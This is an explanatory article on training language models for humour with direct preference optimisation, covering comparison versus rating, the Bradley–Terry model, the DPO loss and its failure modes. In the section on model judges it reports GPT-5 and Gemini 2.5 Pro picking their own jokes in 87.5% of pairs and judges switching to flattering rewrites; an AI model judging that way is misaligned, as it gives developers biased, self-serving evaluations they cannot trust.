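# Direct preference optimisation for humour and other subjective qualities: training on comparisons when quality is hard to score

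## Why jokes are easier to compare than to score

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each marked with the answer that a judge, usually a person, preferred. Rafailov and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, and it is now one of the standard ways to shape how a model writes. Practitioners often recommend it for humour, tone and style, because people can usually say which of two jokes is funnier but struggle to say how funny either one is. Psychologists worked out the statistics of such comparisons in the 1920s, and experiments since then have mostly, though not always, supported the idea that comparing is easier than scoring.

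A language model writes by predicting what comes next in a text, which it learns to do from a huge body of general writing. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples to change how it behaves. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the simplest form, the examples are answers for the model to imitate. A developer who wants a funnier model would collect good jokes, but good jokes alone don't show the model how a joke fails.

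A preference pair consists of a prompt (say, "write a joke about airports"), a chosen answer and a rejected one. In a pairwise comparison, a rater decides which of two jokes is better without scoring either. In pointwise scoring, a rater scores each joke alone, for example from 1 to 5 for funniness. Scores can also be turned into pairs, since a joke that scored 4 can be the chosen answer and one that scored 2 the rejected answer. A developer using DPO therefore still has to choose between asking raters for comparisons and asking them for scores.

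Some tasks need neither scores nor comparisons from people. A program, for example, can be checked by running tests. Funniness has no such check, and theory does not supply one. In *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, which describes a joke-writing system, Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026) note that there are many partly overlapping theories of humour and conclude that a universal definition is unlikely to be much use for training or testing a model. What people laugh at depends on who they are and on the setting. Tikhonov and Ivanov would therefore treat a label on a joke as one sample from a distribution of preferences rather than as a fact about the joke.

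The usual measure of that spread is inter-annotator agreement, which is how far people who label the same items give the same labels. Its common statistics, such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Tikhonov and Ivanov cite a kappa of about 0.49 for a set of puns. In *HumorRank*, a system for ranking models by their jokes, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) had three people pick the funnier joke in 90 closely matched pairs and got an alpha of 0.416. People disagreed this much even when comparing, which is supposedly the easy judgement. The case for comparing must therefore be that scoring adds noise to honest differences in taste, not that comparing makes people agree about jokes.

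### What goes wrong with a rating scale

Some of that noise comes from the same person rating the same item differently. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked people to rate words and short phrases from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive), and repeated 180 of the terms a few minutes to a few days apart. In 37% of the repeats, the same person gave a different answer, off by 1.27 points on average. The longer the interval, the more often the answers differed. A joke is harder to place on a scale than a short phrase.

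Raters also favour one part of a scale, often the middle, so their scores bunch together and do little to separate better jokes from worse ones. Ajayi and Mitra found an extreme case with a model judge, meaning a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a person. They had Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B rate about 12,000 jokes about news headlines on four aspects of humour from 1 to 5, and combined the results into a mark out of 100. The mark was exactly 70 for 88.5% of the jokes, and for almost a third of the headlines, every joke got the same mark. A plain scale from 1 to 20 hardly helped, as 82.7% of the scores fell between 13 and 16.

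Raters also differ in how harshly they score. This distorts the scores most when each rater sees only some of the jokes, for example when a harsh rater scores jokes A and B and a generous one scores B and C.

| | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh rater | 3 | 2 | – |
| Generous rater | – | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

Ranking the jokes by average score gives C, B, A. But the harsh rater liked A better than B, and the generous rater liked B better than C, so their comparisons give the reverse order, A, B, C. C had the highest average only because it happened to go to the generous rater.

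A common fix in survey work is to subtract each rater's own average from their scores. The harsh rater's average is 2.5, so A becomes +0.5 and B becomes −0.5. The generous rater's average is 4.5, so B becomes +0.5 and C becomes −0.5. The new averages are 0.5 for A, 0 for B and −0.5 for C, which puts the jokes back in the right order. Having both people rate all three jokes would also work here, because their harshness and generosity would then affect every joke equally. For a small set of jokes and patient raters, this may be enough.

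Subtracting each rater's average solves only part of the problem. It assumes that all raters saw jokes of about the same quality, so if a rater was given two excellent jokes, the adjustment makes them look ordinary. A single adjustment per rater also can't correct for drift in their scoring within a session. The scale has a maximum, so the generous rater who gave B a 5 can't give a better joke a higher score. Raters also use different amounts of the scale, and someone who uses all of it affects the jokes' average scores more than someone who stays between 3 and 4.

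Rescaling each rater's scores to a common spread solves only part of this last problem. As Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) explain in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, one rater's step from 1 to 2 may be bigger than their step from 2 to 3, and rescaling the whole range doesn't even that out. They build on a proof by the computer scientist Craig Boutilier that averaging across people is sound if everyone agrees on which possible outcomes are best and worst and on the value of each. In translation, a correct and an incorrect reference might set those two values, but stories and jokes have no single best version to use as a reference.

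Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also prove that whole-number scores can reverse a preference even with a single, perfectly consistent rater. In their analysis, the rater privately values each text between 0 and 5 and reports that value rounded up to a whole number. Suppose comic X has two jokes worth 2.9 each, and comic Y has two worth 2.1 and 3.1. X's jokes both get a 3, while Y's get a 3 and a 4. Y wins on average rating, 3.5 to 3, although X's jokes are worth more on average, 2.9 to 2.6. Such a reversal can happen only when the two sides are close, but that is normal when a developer tests a new model against the previous one. A continuous scale fixes this particular problem. Comparisons would not have found the right answer in this example either, because each of X's jokes beats one of Y's and loses to the other, which makes a draw.

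### Thurstone, Bradley and Terry

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone published his "law of comparative judgment" in 1927. He had observed that people tell two stimuli apart more reliably than they put a value on one, as *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts. His law converts many such comparisons into positions on a scale. It assumes that each item has a hidden position and that a person's impression of the item varies randomly around it. The person picks whichever of two items seems greater at that moment, so they almost always order items correctly when the positions are far apart but often reverse them when the positions are close.

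Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, set out the simplest version, known as Case V, in which the random part follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve. If A sits at x and B at y, then

P(A beats B) = Φ((x − y) / σ)

where σ is the size of the wobble and Φ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given value. Equal positions give 50%. The further x rises above y, the closer the chance comes to 100%.

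In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a model that swaps the normal curve for the very similar logistic one. With the wobble set to 1, the Bradley–Terry model is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(y − x))

It looks simpler still in terms of strengths. Give A the strength a = e^x and B the strength b = e^y, and the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

So the odds of A beating B are just a to b. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time. Those are odds of 3 to 1, so A is three times as strong as B. If B also beats C 75% of the time, B is three times as strong as C. That makes A nine times as strong as C, and the model predicts that A will beat C nine times in ten, or 90%, even if nobody has ever put the two side by side. (Thurstone's version gives 91%.)

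That 90% is a prediction that data can contradict. If A beats C only 60% of the time, no set of strengths fits all three results. The model assumes that one number per joke explains every choice, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. This assumption can fail, for example, when audiences have opposed tastes.

To fit the model, a computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded choices most probable. Only the differences between strengths affect the predictions, so adding the same amount to every joke's strength changes nothing, and the scale has no natural zero. If one group of jokes is never compared with another, even indirectly through other jokes, the comparisons can't determine the distance between the groups.

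Many leaderboards report the same strengths as Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. A 400-point lead on this scale means odds of 10 to 1, so the 75% in the example corresponds to a lead of about 191 points. On one HumorRank leaderboard, judged by Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 has 1,315 points for its jokes and Kimi K2 has 1,242. With that 73-point lead, GPT-5 should win about 60% of their comparisons.

Some leaderboards copy chess federations and update ratings after each game. The winner gains a fixed factor times the difference between the actual and expected result, and the loser loses the same number of points. With a factor of 32, a joke with a 75% chance of winning gains 8 points if it wins and drops 24 if it loses. These Elo ratings depend on the order of the games, so Ajayi and Mitra instead fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the results at once. As a check, they also keep a running Elo rating,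 averaged over ten shuffled orders.

DPO assumes that a judge chooses between two answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, so it has that model's strengths and weaknesses.

### Comparing against scoring in experiments

A direct comparison of two jokes may contain less noise than one derived from their scores, if people don't compare jokes by scoring each and then subtracting. Shah and colleagues raise this possibility in response to a reasonable argument that comparisons can't be better than scores, because scores can be turned into comparisons by checking which is higher, while a comparison can't be turned back into two scores. They point out that this argument assumes people do score and subtract when they compare.

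Shah and colleagues tested scoring against comparison in seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and gave the revised results in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015). For each task, they recruited 100 workers and randomly assigned each one to give scores or make comparisons. They then converted the scores into comparisons and counted errors. The tasks involving taglines and search results had no right answers, so "error" there means how often workers disagreed with one another.

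| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
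| Taglines for a product | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing was quicker than scoring in all seven tasks and more accurate or consistent in six. The exception was judging taglines, which matters for humour because a tagline is the closest thing on the list to a joke. It is a short line written to please, and it has no right answer. Workers who compared taglines disagreed 44% of the time and workers who scored them disagreed 42% of the time, while random choices would give 50%.

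A theoretical result in the same work helps explain the mixed results. As the number of items and judgements changes, the error of the final estimates changes at the same rate for both methods, so the better method depends on the noise in a single judgement. A comparison carries less information than a score, so it has to be less noisy by enough to make up for that. In their earlier paper, Shah and colleagues advise running a small trial of both methods on items with known answers and measuring the noise. Jokes have no known answers, so a trial can measure only consistency.

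Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the reliability of a nine-point rating scale with that of best-worst scaling, a method related to pairwise comparison. In best-worst scaling, raters see four items and pick the highest and the lowest, which settles the order of five of the six pairs, all but the middle two. Workers judged how positive 3,207 words and short phrases were, and each method got the same number of answers, about 64,000. The researchers then randomly split each method's answers into halves, ranked the terms from each half and checked how well the two rankings matched. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the nine-point scale.

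The overall figures understate the advantage of best-worst scaling. It needed only 30% as many answers to reach the split-half reliability of 0.95 that the rating scale reached with all of its answers. The difference was also larger on hard cases. For positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", split-half reliability was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings. The rating scale did worse the more thought an item took, which is some reason to expect it to have trouble with jokes.

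In a third experiment, reported in *RankME* (2018), Novikova and colleagues tested whole sentences written by computers. They took 100 outputs from each of three text-generating systems and had three crowd workers judge every output by three methods. The first was a six-point scale. The second was magnitude estimation, in which a reference text has a set number and a text that seems twice as good gets twice the number. The third, RankME, combines scoring with comparison by having workers use magnitude estimation while ranking all the competing texts against one another. When workers judged one quality at a time, a reliability measure on which 1 is perfect rose for naturalness from 0.12 on the six-point scale to 0.27 with magnitude estimation and 0.42 with RankME. For overall quality, it rose from 0.41 to 0.60 and then 0.68. For informativeness, which is closer to a matter of fact, the six-point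 scale already reached 0.78 and RankME added little.

The layout of the task affected reliability about as much as the method did. When workers judged all three qualities on one screen, reliability for overall quality fell to 0.02 with the six-point scale and 0.10 with RankME. On informativeness, the six-point scale was then more reliable than RankME (0.93 versus 0.72), so a badly designed comparison can be less reliable than a well-designed rating.

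In two studies from 2026, experts both compared and scored the same material. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists, five for each of three genres, judge 150 Chinese paintings. The specialists' rankings agreed more when they compared paintings (0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when they scored them from 1 to 5 (0.697). They made many more comparisons than ratings, but comparing still produced more agreement when the researchers equalised the numbers. The difference tended to be largest for the more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception.

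Yang and colleagues worked with practising lawyers on 30 legal tasks. For each task, they had a model write answers at three levels of quality, then tested which method recovered the intended order. Comparisons achieved an average rank correlation of 0.908, while scoring against a detailed checklist achieved 0.150 and took more than twice as long. Because the study tested a checklist rather than a simple overall mark, it mainly casts doubt on whether experts can write down in advance what makes an answer good. They are even less likely to be able to do so for jokes. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports a smaller result in the same direction, with people judging image captions faster and agreeing more when they compared them.

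None of these experiments used jokes. The closest test on jokes used data from a website called Humor Arena, but it tested automatic predictors of people's choices. Comparing generally helps most when the judgement is complex or a matter of taste, and judging jokes is both. However, the tagline results suggest that this pattern may not hold for short comic lines.

### What comparisons cost

A single comparison records which joke won but not by how much. The record is the same whether the winner was hilarious and the loser dreadful or the two were almost equally funny. Having many people judge the same pair recovers some of the lost information, because a 90% win rate implies a wider gap than a 55% one. But the model estimates the gap entirely from how much raters disagree. When every rater picks A, the best-fitting strength for A tends to infinity, and the data no longer show whether A is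 somewhat better or vastly better.

Comparisons can mislead because they don't record how much better one option is than the other. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that a system may win more than half of its comparisons even though people would rather have the other system, if it occasionally fails catastrophically. For example, a joke writer might usually be slightly funnier than its rival but otherwise be grossly offensive.

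A comparison also doesn't show whether either joke is funny, because one has to win even when both are bad. The Bradley–Terry scale has no zero, so more comparisons among the same jokes can't reveal that all of them are poor. Zhao and colleagues got round this by combining comparisons with scores. They used comparisons to rank the paintings, and used the paintings whose scores the experts agreed on most closely to place that ranking on the 1-to-5 scale.

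Another drawback of comparisons is that the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of jokes. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n jokes, which is 45 for ten jokes, 4,950 for a hundred and 499,500 for a thousand. The number of ratings grows only in proportion to the number of jokes. For this reason, *DISRQAD* (2026), a collection of computer-sharpened images with human judgements of their quality, used comparisons for a trial on 50 images and then direct ratings for the rest, with at least 13 per image.

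Nobody has to compare every pair, however. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* shows which selections of pairs are enough. Comparing each joke with a small, fixed number of others is as good as comparing all pairs, apart from a constant factor, provided the pairs connect the whole set well. With ten comparisons per joke, a hundred jokes need 500 pairs instead of 4,950. Comparing every joke with one reference joke also works. A chain, in which each joke is compared only with its neighbours, works badly because the errors add up along the chain. Two groups connected by a single pair also work badly.

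Studies of real rankings also suggest that a fraction of the possible pairs can be enough. Zhao and colleagues collected half of the pairs and estimated that the resulting order would correlate at 0.986 with the order from all of them. Ajayi and Mitra matched models of similar standing, as a chess tournament does, and needed only a third of the pairings. The rankings from two different model judges then agreed at 0.861, compared with 0.889 when every pairing was used. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, tested several procedures for choosing the next pair based on earlier results, though only on simulated data. The number of possible pairs matters less for DPO, which trains on whatever pairs are available and never needs a complete ranking.

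A subtler drawback of comparing is that it magnifies small differences, including irrelevant ones. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) studied this in model judges. They had a judge choose between two answers, rewrote the losing answer to be more confident, wordier or more flattering without changing its content, and asked again. The judge switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when it compared the two, and in 9% when it scored each one separately.

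The judges also saw pairs of answers that followed their instructions equally well. Judges that scored the answers separately gave both the same mark 85% to 93% of the time. Judges that compared them declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although a tie was one of the options. This is a serious problem for DPO because a choice between equals enters the training data as a chosen and a rejected answer, and the model learns whatever swayed the judge.

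It is uncertain how far this applies to jokes. Tripathi and colleagues used four open models from 2024 as judges, and their tie test concerned formatting instructions, where a confident tone is irrelevant. Delivery is part of a joke's quality, so a rewrite that sounds more assured may actually be funnier. Scores can also be steady because the judge gives nearly everything a 70, which makes them useless for telling jokes apart.

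Newer judges have also done better with pairs. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) tested how well models could predict people's emotional reactions to news items. A scale that pooled comparisons from five judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, agreed with human ratings 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than direct scores from those two models did. Judges that agree well with people on average can still have a particular bias. In a small trial on five headlines, Ajayi and Mitra had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro choose the funnier of two jokes, and each model chose its own joke in 87.5% of the pairs that included one.

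## How direct preference optimisation learns from pairs

A preference pair records that one joke beat another, and developers need a way to use that record to change the model. Before DPO, they usually used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. Developers first train a separate reward model to give any answer a numerical score, so that differences between scores predict raters' choices under the Bradley–Terry model. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a single formula can replace both stages. The formula's derivation explains why DPO needs comparisons and where it is likely to go wrong with jokes.

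### From rewards to probabilities

RLHF looks for the model that maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the reference model)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, usually after SFT. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers that the model in training writes. It is zero when both models assign the same probability to every answer. Beta (β) sets how strongly this distance is penalised. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards strange text that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, or produce the same high-scoring joke over and over.

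Mathematicians had an exact solution to this kind of problem before DPO. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on RLHF, derives it line by line. Dividing the objective by β and flipping its sign turns the task into minimising the average of

log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β)) )

where r(x,y) is the reward. If the bottom of that fraction were a set of probabilities adding up to 1, the whole expression would be another Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is smallest when its two distributions are identical. The bottom actually adds up to some other number, Z(x), so the derivation divides by Z(x) to make it a proper distribution. That leaves over a term, −log Z(x), which the model in training can't affect. The best model is therefore

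π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model knows only three jokes about airports.

| | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference probability | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Best probability with β = 1 | 18% | 29% | 53% |
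| Best probability with β = 0.5 | 4% | 16% | 80% |

The lower beta lets the rewards count for more, so joke C takes over.

A real model can write an astronomical number of answers, and Z(x) is a sum over all of them. Nobody can compute it, which is why developers used reinforcement learning to approach the solution step by step. Rafailov and colleagues instead rearranged the solution to give the reward:

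r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

With β = 1, the log-ratios for jokes A, B and C are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, and log Z(x) is 1.03. Adding 1.03 to each log-ratio recovers the rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Each reward still includes the uncomputable term, log Z(x), but that term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for all three jokes.

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Subtracting A's reward from C's gives 0.97 − (−1.03) = 2, and Z(x) has gone. In general,

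P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( β log(π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model. Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can compute.

Z(x) cancels only because the formula subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. A score for a single joke, such as 4 out of 5, would have to equal the whole reward, including Z(x), so this derivation can't use it. It also can't compare a joke written for a prompt about airports with one written for a prompt about cats, because each prompt has its own Z(x). A developer who has scores must first turn them into pairs of answers to the same prompt.

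Rafailov and colleagues also prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change the predicted choices or the best model, so DPO's rewards have no natural zero either.

To train a model, DPO replaces the unknown best model π* with the model in training and makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one pair, the number that training tries to reduce, is

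loss = −log σ( β × [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))] )

### One update in numbers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The log-probability of a joke is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. DPO needs four of these sums for each pair, one for each joke under each of the two models.

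Suppose beta is 0.1 and, partway through training, the chosen joke's log-probability is 2 above its value under the reference model, while the rejected joke's is 1 below. The chosen joke is now about seven times as likely as it was, and the rejected joke a little over a third as likely. The difference between the two changes is 2 − (−1) = 3, and multiplying by beta gives a margin of 0.3. The modelled chance that a rater prefers the chosen joke is σ(0.3), or 57.4%, and the loss is −log 0.574 = 0.554.

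The next update uses the gradient to change the model in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. This pushes the log-probability of the chosen joke up and that of the rejected joke down. The strength of the push is beta times a weight, which is the probability the current model gives to the rejected joke being preferred, here 1 − 0.574 = 0.426. If the update widens the gap from 3 to 4, the modelled preference rises to 59.9%, the loss falls to 0.513 and the weight falls to 0.401.

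| Gap in log-probability changes | Margin (β = 0.1) | Modelled preference | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −1.0 | 26.9% | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 57.4% | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| 22 | 2.2 | 90.0% | 0.105 | 0.100 |
| 46 | 4.6 | 99.0% | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Every pair starts in the second row, with a weight of one half, because the model in training begins as a copy of the reference model. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) gives the same starting weight. Pairs that the model orders wrongly get more weight, and pairs it already orders correctly get less. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's writing could become incoherent.

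The table also shows how a high beta keeps the model close to where it started. With beta at 1 instead of 0.1, a gap of 3 would give a modelled preference of 95.3% and a weight of only 0.047, so training on that pair would nearly stop. With beta at 0.1, the gap has to reach about 22 before the modelled preference is 90%.

The original experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In these tests, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF with the standard algorithm, and matched or beat RLHF on summaries and single-turn dialogue. Those models are small by today's standards, but DPO still uses the same loss.

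### What can go wrong with jokes

The loss does not require the chosen joke to become more likely. If its log-probability had fallen by 5 and the rejected joke's by 8, the gap would still be 3 and the loss still 0.554. Both jokes would be less likely than before, and the lost probability would have gone to other text that no rater had judged.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that its effects can be severe. They trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

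Their explanation is geometric. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers that partly encode its meaning. Training on a pair moves the model along the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. When the two are alike, most of what they share cancels out, and what remains may point in a very different direction from the chosen answer. Razin and colleagues found the same pattern with full-length answers. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two answers the model represented most similarly prevented the drop, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

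This is awkward for humour, because the clearest way to show a person why a joke works is to ruin it by changing one word of the punchline. The model may represent the two versions almost identically. Razin and colleagues didn't test jokes, and they point out that displacement is harmless when the probability goes to answers as good as the chosen one. But good jokes are rare among a model's possible outputs, so the probability is unlikely to go to them.

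DPO is also sensitive to answer length. A longer answer's log-probability is a sum over more tokens, so it can change the margin more. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a strong correlation between length and the reward implied by DPO's formula, and a corrected loss that made answers 10% to 40% shorter. Park and Ermon (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, also found that DPO exploits raters' preference for long answers. Their length penalty improved length-controlled win rates by up to 20%. Extra length is mostly a nuisance in the summaries and dialogue they studied, but a joke is ruined if it goes on to explain its punchline.

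DPO can exaggerate any surface feature that separates chosen from rejected answers. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with bold headings in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which normally wrote 5.9 bold sections per answer, and trained it on pairs in which the chosen answer had three bold sections and the rejected one had two. Afterwards it wrote 81.1 on average, making nearly every word a heading. SFT on the same three-section answers reduced the number to 4.4, because SFT imitates the example itself, whereas DPO had amplified the difference between the two answers. Similarly, if the funnier jokes in a data set contain slightly more exclamation marks, a model trained on them with DPO could use far more.

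### When one judgement looks like certainty

Raters often disagree about jokes, yet most preference pairs are judged only once. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, analyse what DPO does with such data. Suppose 80% of people would prefer joke A to joke B, but the developer asks only one person, who picks A. In the data, A wins 100% of the time. As with any unanimous verdict, the best-fitting gap is infinite, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. In the limit, joke B has a probability of zero whatever the value of beta, so the penalty for moving away from the reference model no longer has any effect.

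They confirmed this with toy problems rather than language models. With three options and one judgement per pair (A beat B, A beat C and B beat C), DPO learned to always choose A at every penalty strength they tried. They argue that RLHF is less prone to the problem because its reward model in practice never learns the infinite rewards that the data imply. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

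Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives the gap a target. Its loss for a pair is

(gap − 1/(2β))²

where the gap is the same difference in log-probability changes as in DPO. With beta at 0.1 the target is 5. The pair in the worked example, with a gap of 3, would move up to 5 and stop, and a pair that overshot would come back. Take two equally likely jokes, one of which always wins. DPO drives the winner to 100% for any beta, while IPO takes it to 62% with beta at 1 and 99% with beta at 0.1, so the setting keeps its meaning.

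IPO also changes which joke counts as best. DPO in effect uses the log-odds of winning, so going from 97% to 99% counts about as much as going from 50% to 75%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared the two methods on four options. One option beat each of the others 75% of the time. Another beat one rival 99% of the time but lost to the other two 75% of the time. At one setting, IPO favoured the first option and DPO favoured the second. A comedy writer would probably want the first, which usually beats every rival. However, IPO does not prevent likelihood displacement. It also depends only on a difference, and Razin and colleagues saw similar drops with it.

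In real training, the gap never becomes infinite because developers stop after a few passes through the data. Asking more people to judge each pair also helps limit the gap. If six out of ten people prefer joke A, a developer can enter all ten verdicts, six for joke A and four for the other joke. The DPO loss is then lowest when the modelled preference for joke A is 60%, which means a gap of about 4 if beta is 0.1.

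### Which pairs teach the most

A developer with a limited budget can spend it on improving the preferred jokes or on widening the gap in quality between preferred and rejected jokes. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that the quality of the preferred answers matters far more. They used a reward model to sort five answers to each prompt into tiers from best to worst, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations of these tiers. These are the results for one set of prompts on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a model judge compares answers to general requests, with a correction for length.

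| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | – | 12.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |

Improving the chosen answers raised the win rate by more than 10 points, while changing the rejected answers moved it by about 3. But better chosen answers also widen the quality gap within each pair, so Pan and colleagues built further data sets to separate the two effects. Improving the chosen answers still added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held roughly constant, whereas widening the gap with the same chosen answers added only 0.8 to 1.4.

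They also tested a version of DPO in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the model keeps writing new rejected ones as it trains. It scored 37.6%, against 35.8% for SFT on the chosen answers, so in that setting DPO mostly imitates the chosen answers.

Geng and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs in which both answers came from weaker models. SFT on the chosen answers cut its average score on eight general benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5. In a larger experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the answers of a 3-billion-parameter model to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The trained model matched Tülu 3, a leading open model at the time, whose developers had used much larger models to write and judge their pairs. Once the chosen answers were not much worse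 than the model's own, the size of the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers mattered most.

The two findings may be compatible. When the chosen answers are better than anything the model would write, it gains a lot by imitating them, and the rejected answers hardly matter. When the chosen answers are no better than the model's own, it can learn only from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers. If this is right, the quality of the chosen joke would matter most when training on jokes by professional comedians, while the gap between the two jokes would matter most when training on pairs the model wrote itself.

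Work from 2026 mostly supports using pairs whose answers differ widely in score. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, split a popular data set into three groups by the difference between the two answers' scores and trained on 5,000 pairs from each. Models did better when trained on pairs with larger differences. About half the pairs in that data set, and about half in another, differed by less than one point. Pang and colleagues made the closest pairs somewhat useful by switching to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for them, which teaches the model to imitate the chosen answer without training it to avoid the other one.

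*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that good chosen answers are not enough when the rejected ones are nearly as good. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports that, on reasoning tasks, training on the 5,000 pairs with the widest gaps in quality worked about as well as training on the full set of 16,500, and sometimes better.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a Japanese language model, applies both lessons in its rules for choosing pairs. A model judge scored several answers to each prompt from 1 to 10, and the best and worst became a pair. For most of the data, the developers kept a pair only if the best answer scored above 6 and the two scores differed by at least 2. They also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

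None of these studies used jokes, and nearly all of them measured quality with a model's scores. Humour is hard to score, and comparisons were supposed to avoid that difficulty. If a model gave nearly every joke the same score, a developer would have few pairs with a wide gap to choose from. Asking several people which joke they prefer would measure the gap better, but ten verdicts on a pair cost ten times as much as one.

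### What OpenAI and Microsoft recommend

OpenAI presents DPO as a way to learn subjective preferences and lists chat messages with the right tone and style among its best uses. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide for developers, recommends DPO where several answers could be valid and there is no objective measure of quality. It lists SFT as a poor fit for tasks where quality is subjective. Microsoft's *Direct preference optimization (preview)* similarly recommends DPO when there is no clear-cut correct answer and tone or style matters, although its sample training pair is a multiple-choice science question with one right answer. It adds that DPO is practical because many companies already have preference data in their user logs and A/B tests.

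This advice is sensible, but it isn't evidence that DPO makes models funnier, or even that it beats SFT on matters of taste. Microsoft gives no test results. OpenAI's worked example trains a customer-service assistant to sound cheerful, using 500 pairs written by GPT-4.1 mini. Each pair has one reply from an "outrageously friendly" agent and one from a terse agent. A model judge then scores replies for enthusiasm, which is much easier to recognise than wit. The example doesn't include an SFT-only model for comparison. OpenAI also asks for preferences without cycles, but a group of people with different senses of humour may not provide them.

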